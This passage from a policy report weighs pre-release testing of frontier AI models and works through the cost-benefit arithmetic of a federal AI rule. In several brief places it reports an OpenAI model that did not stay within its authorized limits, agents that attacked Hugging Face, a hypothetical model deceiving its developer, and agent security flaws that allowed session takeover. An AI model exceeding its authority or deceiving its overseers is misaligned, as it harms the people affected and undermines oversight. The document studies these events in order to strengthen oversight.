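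Even good assessments may not reach the people who decide. In 2026, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. This willingness to interfere with releases is encouraging for the last of the four steps, but according to Transformer, the center was only marginally involved. It apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, though its results seem to have had little influence on officials.

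Moving the center closer to the president might help with this. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. The Associated Press later reported that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think the change could bring the center more prominence and money, while critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry. Both could happen, and better access to decision-makers makes a tester more useful only if they can't change the results.

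### When test results changed a release

The best evidence for testing is that it has led developers to give up something valuable. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. The company seems to have looked for a relevant danger, found it, told someone with authority and held back the product.

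OpenAI had also restricted the earlier GPT-6 Astra. After deciding the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its own framework, it limited the most powerful cyber features to a small group of testers, Axios reported in September. Restricting features costs a company less than withholding a model because it can still sell the rest of the product, so this is probably the response a regulator could expect most often.

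OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes smaller adjustments. OpenAI treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and adapted its safeguards to each model's abilities. The rating led to precautions, but it is harder to tell whether they were adequate, because OpenAI chose the threshold, made the rating and designed the safeguards.

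Outside testers have found problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with other techniques to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also described fixes it made after Britain's AI Security Institute tested its safeguards against biological misuse.

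Transformer reports that two more recent safety reports, OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, each list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American center. The American center may have found others that the companies did not publish. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers, so these cases show that developers will sometimes let outsiders look for flaws without being ordered to.

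These fixes are better evidence about misuse than about loss of control. A tester who gets past a safeguard can retry the method after the repair to see whether it still works. It is harder to check whether a model will stay within its limits during months of internal use.

OpenAI also changed its conduct after the Hugging Face incident. It locked away the research model, delayed major training runs and began building more isolated test environments, and it was still delaying Astra's release in late August. But it made these changes after agents had attacked another company. Warnings in May and June had not been enough to stop the evaluation. The record is therefore mixed even within one developer, because test results affected what OpenAI released but for several weeks did not affect how it tested.

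### What would a mandate add?

A federal mandate would add less than these cases suggest, because the developers acted without one. By May 2026, all five major American developers had agreed to let the center test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. If they would have continued to allow this without a mandate, the testing and the fixes it produces belong in the baseline.

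Suppose developers already carry out 80 percent of the testing that a rule would require, and that full testing removes 24 percent of the risk. Voluntary testing then removes about 19 percent, and full compliance with a mandate would add only about 5 percentage points. If the mandate also sent results to an official who could delay a release, and this raised the success rate of each of the last two steps from 70 to 90 percent, full compliance would remove about 40 percent of the risk. That is a gain of about 20 points over voluntary testing, most of it from what happens after the test.

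The clearest gap in the voluntary system is in reporting. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, no general federal law requires a developer to disclose dangerous behavior found in testing if it has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. A model that tries to deceive its developer but causes no leak, loss or injury might not trigger any of these rules. A federal duty to report such near misses could give the government information it does not now receive.

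A mandate could also give outside evaluators more independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight the public could rely on. A law could remove the developer's veto while still protecting trade secrets.

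OpenAI chose to publish a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack and to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate. Some matters remained undisclosed, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Such records would help investigators, but publishing all of them could reveal attack methods.

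Finally, a mandate would still require testing when developers found it inconvenient. A developer that voluntarily shelves one model because of a test result can release the next one despite the same result, and Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause, which shows how quickly a policy can change. This may be the strongest reason for a legal duty, but the duty's value depends on how likely developers are to stop testing without it, which nobody can estimate well.

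### The dispute over transparency duties

Supporters of transparency duties expect the information to help governments write better rules later, but don't claim that publishing documents will prevent a disaster. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that acting early could entrench bad policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. They see California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence in the meantime, with companies designing their own precautions and the government checking their claims. They acknowledge that California needs stronger evaluators and enough information about serious incidents.

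Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, Dean Ball of the advisory group joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves don't make their argument wrong.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the government may one day need to slow the riskiest research, and that it won't be able to do this well unless it has prepared. They want the government to see more of how developers use AI to build new AI, and to have more expertise to interpret what it learns. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a similar disclosure requirement, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose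 how they use AI* (2026).

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that letting developers police their own models, without a clear role for the government, weakens independent checks. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, questioned the purpose of government testing if companies also set up their own evaluation systems and hire their own evaluators. Both were criticizing the present voluntary arrangements rather than disclosure, and Toh wants more public explanation of decisions about AI. The concern about box-ticking is closer to Coglianese and Lazer's warning about plans that are cheap to carry out than to either of these criticisms.

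False assurance could cancel a test's benefits. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and each would cause one unit of harm if released to everyone at once. Developers release every model gradually, which halves the total harm to 5 units. If a new testing rule catches half of the dangerous models before release and developers still release the rest gradually, harm falls to 2.5 units. But if developers treat a pass as proof of safety and release those models to everyone at once, the five dangerous models that the test missed cause 5 units of harm, the same as before the rule. If the test catches only three of the ten and developers release the rest at once, harm rises to 7 units.

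The disagreement therefore depends partly on what people do after a reassuring result. METR's published warning about its own evaluation is a good example of how to avoid false assurance, but a company's sales staff or a busy official might repeat the conclusion without the warning. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes limiting the safety claims that developers can make from a test when a model behaves differently outside it. A regulator could adopt that idea by requiring developers to state what each test can't rule out.

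Whether compliance reduces catastrophic risk also depends on whether governments use the information they receive. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This shows that a transparency law can spread, but supporters also expect the evidence to lead to better rules, and it is too early to know whether it will. If the federal office that received the reports had no staff to read them and could not publish what it learned, the critics would probably be right.

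## How should compliance enter an analysis of a federal AI rule?

Analysts should estimate what each developer would do with and without the rule, and weight the difference by that developer's share of the risk. They can then calculate how effective the rule's requirements would have to be to justify their cost. A single compliance rate leaves out the testing and reporting developers already do, and it can obscure a violation by the developer with the largest share of the risk. When the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for large AI models in 2024, it published neither a compliance rate nor a dollar figure for benefits.

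### The 2024 Commerce proposal

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. A company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if it planned within the next six months to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with very large computing clusters would have had the same duty. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have had to cover the company's training plans, who held the model's weights and how the company protected them, and the results of any relevant red-team tests. The proposal did not itself require a company to run tests.

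The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or just over eight weeks of one person's work. At $150 an hour (an invented figure), the industry would spend $750,000 a year.

Commerce treated the rule as significant under Executive Order 12866. In estimating hours, it presumably assumed that every covered company would report, since it didn't mention any that might not. The bureau could have drawn evidence about compliance from a mandatory survey it sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. The share that answered fully and on time would have been a useful first estimate, although answering one survey is easier than reporting every quarter. The Federal Register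 notice doesn't give that share.

Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as neither enacted nor finalized, based on a copy from November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025. The precedent therefore gives analysts a count of firms and hours, but no record of whether firms would have complied.

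For a rule this cheap, the compliance rate hardly affects whether benefits exceed costs. If AI catastrophes caused an expected loss of $1 billion a year, a rule costing $750,000 would break even by preventing less than 0.1 percent of that loss. But the bureau wanted the information mainly to help the government decide whether to act, for example by helping to protect models used in defense from cyberattack. The benefit depended on those later decisions, and the estimate of hours did not include their cost.

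EPA's guidelines suggest valuing information by the cost of the worse decisions people make without it. EPA had households in mind, but the method also works for an official deciding whether to delay a model. Suppose one new model in 50 would cause $1 billion of harm, and delaying any model long enough to fix it costs $30 million. An official who can't tell the models apart should let them all go ahead, because the expected harm is $20 million per model, less than the cost of a delay. With accurate reports, the official delays only the dangerous one, at a cost of $0.6 million per model when averaged over all 50. The reports are therefore worth $19.4 million per model.

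If a rule requires reports on 50 models and only the developer of the one dangerous model fails to report, compliance is 98 percent. The reports are worthless, though, unless officials treat the missing one as a warning.

### A model of the benefit

For a rule with several duties, an analyst can extend the formula used for the 100 plants:

yearly benefit = expected loss × effectiveness × sum over developers of [share of risk × (practice with the rule − practice without it)]

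Expected loss is the average yearly harm if no developer carried out any of the testing, reporting and other measures the rule would require. Practice is the share of those measures that a developer carries out, whether or not a law demands them. Effectiveness is the share of the risk that full practice would remove.

The numbers in this example are invented. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, which could mean a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. Effectiveness is 10 percent. Five developers already carry out 60 percent of the required practice, and the rule raises this to 100 percent. The yearly benefit is $1 billion × 0.1 × 0.4 = $40 million.

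| Change to the example | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $40 million |
| Practice rises only to 85 percent | $25 million |
| The analyst ignores existing practice | $100 million |
| Effectiveness is 1 percent | $4 million |

In the second row, practice falls 15 percent short of full compliance, but the benefit falls by more than a third, because only practice above the starting point of 60 percent counts as a benefit of the rule. This effect is stronger when the starting point is higher. If practice started at 90 percent and the rule raised it to 95 instead of 100, the benefit would halve.

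Even so, compliance is probably not the largest source of error. Once the rule is in force, the share of developers doing what it requires can't exceed 100 percent, and for most duties it is unlikely to fall below the current share. Effectiveness could plausibly be 1 percent or 30 percent, and estimates of the expected loss vary even more.

Under the formula, average compliance can also misstate the benefit when developers account for unequal shares of the risk. Suppose one developer accounts for half the risk and stays at 60 percent compliance, while the other four rise to 100 percent. Average compliance is 92 percent, which implies a benefit of $32 million. The true benefit is $20 million, because half the risk has not changed. If only the first developer rose to 100 percent and the other four stayed at 60 percent, average compliance would be 68 percent, but the benefit would again be $20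 million. An agency with few inspectors should therefore consider each developer's share of the risk when deciding which ones to inspect.

### Voluntary conduct in the baseline

The 60 percent in the example represents what developers would do without a federal rule. EPA says analysts may typically include voluntary reductions in the baseline if firms would make them without a new regulation. It also says analysts should state their assumptions about firms' future conduct.

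A developer's good voluntary record is therefore a reason to expect high compliance, but it also leaves less for the rule to add. In the table, the rule closes half the gap between existing practice and full practice.

| Existing practice | Practice with the rule | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | $40 million |
| 60% | 80% | $20 million |
| 90% | 95% | $5 million |

The rule with the highest compliance has the smallest benefit. The worst mistake would be to use a good compliance record to forecast 95 percent compliance and then measure the benefit against a baseline of zero compliance. That would put the benefit at $95 million instead of $5 million.

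Analysts can reduce the problem by estimating compliance and benefits separately for each duty. American developers already publish safety frameworks, so an analyst can forecast compliance with a duty to publish them fairly confidently but can claim almost no benefit from it. A duty to report near misses inside the company might add much more benefit, but there is little evidence on how often developers would comply. An agency that combined the two duties could apply the compliance rate for publishing to the benefits of reporting.

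The baseline is also a forecast, so it may differ from current conditions. Several developers have weakened their promises to pause, and other voluntary practices could decline too. If practice without the rule would fall in equal steps from 60 percent in the first year to 40 percent in the fifth, the average benefit over those years would be $50 million, not $40 million. In its 2023 guidance, OMB made the same point about harms that worsen over time. If more capable models raise the expected loss every year, the baseline should include that increase.

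Choosing an assumption is harder when firms act voluntarily to avoid regulation. If Commerce dropped the rule and developers stopped expecting another, practice might fall to 30 percent, and the rule's benefit would be $70 million. If developers still expected Congress or the states to act, practice might stay at 60 percent. Nobody can observe in advance which would happen, so an analyst should show the rule's benefit under both assumptions.

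Developers may also prepare for a rule before it takes effect. Suppose practice rises from 50 to 60 percent between the proposal and the first compliance date. If the proposal caused the rise, it counts toward the rule's benefit, which is then $50 million. If developers made the change for other reasons, the benefit is $40 million. EPA advises starting the analysis before the compliance date when firms are likely to act early, but acknowledges that it is hard to tell why they acted. Interviews with developers' staff might help, although a company has an incentive to say it would have done the work anyway.

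A rule can even lead developers to do less than they did voluntarily. A developer that now gives outside evaluators broad access might cut it back to the legal minimum once a rule sets one. The formula can include this as a negative change in practice, but only if the analyst measures the access evaluators get and not just compliance, since the developer would still comply fully.

### State laws, and a federal rule that replaces them

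EPA tells analysts to include final state regulations in the baseline, along with final federal rules that have not yet taken full effect. Proposed rules stay out of the main baseline because they may change or never become final. By the same reasoning, the baseline for a federal AI rule should include the California, New York and Illinois laws but not bills in other states.

Two EPA rules show how much this can matter. In March 2005, EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, mainly to cut sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. Five days later it issued a rule on mercury. The equipment that plants needed for the first rule also captured mercury, so EPA included those reductions in the baseline, which made the estimated effect of the mercury rule much smaller.

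State AI laws would also reduce the benefits credited to a federal rule. If they raised adoption from 60 to 80 percent, a federal rule that raised it to 100 percent would be credited with $20 million in benefits instead of $40 million. This assumes that developers obey the state laws, but so far there is good evidence that they do so only for the requirement to publish frameworks. EPA's standard assumption of full compliance with existing rules could therefore lead analysts to understate the federal rule's benefits.

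The calculation changes if the federal rule displaces the state laws. Suppose practice would reach 80 percent under the state laws but only 70 percent under the federal rule, because its duties are narrower. The federal rule's benefit is then minus $10 million. An analyst who left out the state laws would start from 60 percent and report a gain of $10 million. OMB's 2023 guidance kept any policy change that a rule causes out of the baseline, so the loss of the state laws would belong in the policy scenario.

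Replacing several state laws with one federal rule could still be worthwhile if it saved developers enough money, and the analyst should count those savings. OMB noted that the local benefits of state regulation may not justify the total cost of a patchwork of state laws. The savings would probably be modest if the state laws require much the same documents.

Whether a federal rule would weaken developers' existing practices could depend largely on the bill's wording. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Representative Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would preempt only state AI laws that are less stringent. Stricter state duties would then remain in force, making the federal rule much less likely to weaken those practices.

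Congress would displace the state laws through the statute, before Commerce wrote any regulation. If an analyst's baseline includes the statute, it therefore excludes the state laws, and the analysis does not count the loss of their protection. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the 2003 circular recommends a baseline without the statute when much of a rule restates requirements that may take effect without the rule. If analysts can separate the parts of the rule over which the agency has discretion, they may measure those parts against a baseline that includes the statute.

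Commerce should measure the regulation's effects against two baselines, one without the statute and one with it. Suppose, ignoring state laws, that the statute alone would raise adoption of the required practices from 60 to 85 percent and the regulation's minimum standards would raise it to 100 percent. The benefit would be $40 million against the baseline without the statute and $15 million against the baseline with it. Congress and the public need the larger figure to judge the whole policy, while Commerce needs the smaller one to decide how strict its standards should be. Each comparison must use the same baseline for costs and benefits. If Commerce reported the $40 million benefit beside only the cost of its own standards, it would overstate the regulation's net benefit by $25 million.

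### How effective would the rule have to be?

Nobody has a good estimate of effectiveness. When one important number is missing, EPA suggests a break-even analysis, in which the analyst finds the value at which benefits equal costs and asks whether the true value is likely to be higher.

Suppose the rule costs $20 million a year. If practice rises from 60 to 100 percent, the benefit is $400 million multiplied by effectiveness, so the rule breaks even at 5 percent effectiveness. If practice rises only to 85 percent, the break-even effectiveness is 8 percent. If the developer with half the risk stays at 60 percent and the others comply fully, it is 10 percent.

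These higher figures assume that the cost stays at $20 million even when compliance falls. If costs fell in proportion, as in the 100-plant example, reaching 85 percent practice would cost $12.5 million and the rule would still break even at 5 percent.

An official may have no idea whether 5 percent effectiveness is realistic, but breaking it into the four steps between running a test and changing a decision can help. If success at all four steps removes the danger completely, and all four are equally likely to succeed, each must succeed about 47 percent of the time for effectiveness to reach 5 percent, and about 53 percent of the time for it to reach 8 percent. People who run tests or receive the results can at least argue about whether a step works half the time.

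The main objection to using break-even analysis for the compliance rate is that the expected loss is missing too. EPA says break-even analysis works best when only one value is missing. When two are missing, the analyst gets a range of break-even combinations and may not know which are relevant.

| Expected yearly loss | Break-even effectiveness at full compliance |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 100% |
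| $200 million | 25% |
| $1 billion | 5% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.05% |

Under this test, someone who expects losses of $100 billion a year would accept almost any rule, even one that produced little except paperwork, while someone who expects losses below $50 million a year would reject even a perfect rule. The analysis does not settle which of them is right, but it makes clear that they disagree about the size of the danger and not about compliance.

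Break-even analysis also can't rank rules by how well they work. Two rules with the same cost and the same change in developers' practices have the same break-even point, even if one is ten times as effective. Agencies should therefore publish both the threshold and their reasons for thinking a particular rule exceeds it.

### Scenarios and expert judgment

If an agency instead reported only the full-compliance result, officials could easily compare it with estimates for other rules, but they would learn nothing from it about the violation they should worry about most. In this example, the result would be $40 million whether or not the leading developer was likely to comply.

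Several scenarios would be more useful than a single compliance rate, especially if each describes what particular developers do. Developers are unlikely to all do 85 percent of what the rule requires. Better scenarios would be one in which all five comply, one in which the leader does not, and one in which a race leads several to skip the same duty. The agency could call the companies A to E to avoid accusing any of them in advance.

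Scenarios have no probabilities attached, so supporters and opponents can each quote the result they prefer. Their number also grows quickly, so EPA prefers to vary one input at a time. EPA sees some value in varying two together but warns that combining several extreme values can produce a very unlikely scenario. For an AI rule, the two inputs to vary together are probably effectiveness and the leading developer's practice.

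Analysts could get the missing probabilities through expert elicitation, a formal process in which they ask several experts to estimate an unknown quantity and combine the answers. OMB suggested in 2023 that it could help with uncertainty about long-term baselines. EPA considers it slow and expensive, and would reserve it for cases where a better estimate justifies the effort.

Combining experts' estimates into one number can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose five experts put the rule's effectiveness at 0.5, 1, 2, 20 and 40 percent. At full compliance, the average of 12.7 percent gives a benefit of about $51 million, or a net gain of $31 million after the $20 million cost. The median of 2 percent gives a benefit of $8 million and a net loss of $12 million. If the experts are equally credible, the average is the better guide to the expected benefit. But the case for the rule then depends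 entirely on the two highest estimates, so an agency should publish all five to let readers see this.

Many leading experts on frontier models work for developers, receive money from them or campaign for regulation. An agency could choose a panel with a mix of these interests and disclose them. It could also check the experts' judgment by asking them to predict outcomes it will soon observe, such as how many incidents developers report in a rule's first year. This would test their views on compliance fairly, but it would be a poor test of their views on catastrophes, which may never occur.

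The most practical combination is a full-compliance estimate for comparison with other rules, a few scenarios for particular developers, and the break-even effectiveness in each scenario. Asking an expert panel to estimate effectiveness is worthwhile only if the break-even point falls within the range that informed people consider plausible. If the rule needs 0.05 percent effectiveness to break even, or 90 percent, a more exact estimate is unlikely to change the decision.

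### Enforcement and audits as alternatives

An agency can influence the compliance rate through inspections, audits and penalties, so it can compare levels of enforcement as it would compare emission limits, rather than assume a rate as if it were outside the agency's control. OMB's 2023 guidance listed methods of ensuring compliance among the alternatives an analyst should consider. For each important provision, it generally called for at least three options: the proposed one, one with greater benefits and one with lower costs. Doing nothing didn't count as the lower-cost option because it is the baseline.

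The table applies this approach to the earlier example, with an expected loss of $1 billion, effectiveness of 10 percent and existing practice of 60 percent. The costs, which are also invented, include spending by developers and the government.

| Option | Yearly cost | Practice | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties without audits | $12 million | 75% | $15 million | $3 million |
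| Yearly audits by auditors the agency chooses | $18 million | 90% | $30 million | $12 million |
| Audits and a permanent government team at each developer | $30 million | 95% | $35 million | $5 million |

Audits add $15 million of benefit at a cost of $6 million. The permanent teams add another $5 million of benefit at a cost of $12 million, so the agency should choose audits without the permanent teams. An analysis that assumed full compliance under every option would have shown the same $40 million benefit for all three, and the cheapest rule, with no audits, would have looked best.

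The permanent teams are worth adding if effectiveness is above 24 percent. At 1 percent, all three options lose money, and the strictest loses the most, because the government is paying to enforce duties that hardly reduce the risk.

Some audits could also make the duties themselves more effective, such as the FRONTIER Act's independent reviews of whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Suppose such a review costs another $10 million a year and raises effectiveness from 10 to 15 percent. The analyst then has to subtract the loss prevented without the rule ($1 billion × 0.1 × 0.6 = $60 million) from the loss prevented with it ($1 billion × 0.15 × 0.9 = $135 million). The benefit is $75 million, compared with $30 million for ordinary audits. Two-thirds of the extra $45 million comes from improving tests that developers already ran. A rule of this kind can therefore have a large benefit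 even where voluntary compliance is already high.

The agency may not get the money to enforce the rule as planned, because Congress sets its budget. An analyst should estimate what developers will do in practice under current funding and under the budget the agency has requested. If the two estimates differ widely, a rule that needs fewer inspectors may be the better choice.

OMB described one such design, which assigns a default value to any firm that fails to submit a required report. An AI regulator could presume that a model is above the danger threshold until the developer submits its test results. This would give the developer a reason to report, and the official in the earlier example would know to delay the one model in 50 with no report. But the presumption works only for models the regulator knows about, and it does not stop a developer from submitting results from a poor test.

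OMB also suggested pilot projects and rules designed to produce data for later decisions. Commerce could begin with duties and no audits, collect incident reports for two years, and then write audit standards that address common failures. EPA notes that waiting for better information can have value, but that analysts must weigh this against the protection lost in the meantime. In the example, two years without audits would forgo $18 million in net benefits. If better standards then added $4 million a year, it would take four and a half years to recover that loss, and by then developers might be building models that the standards no longer fit.
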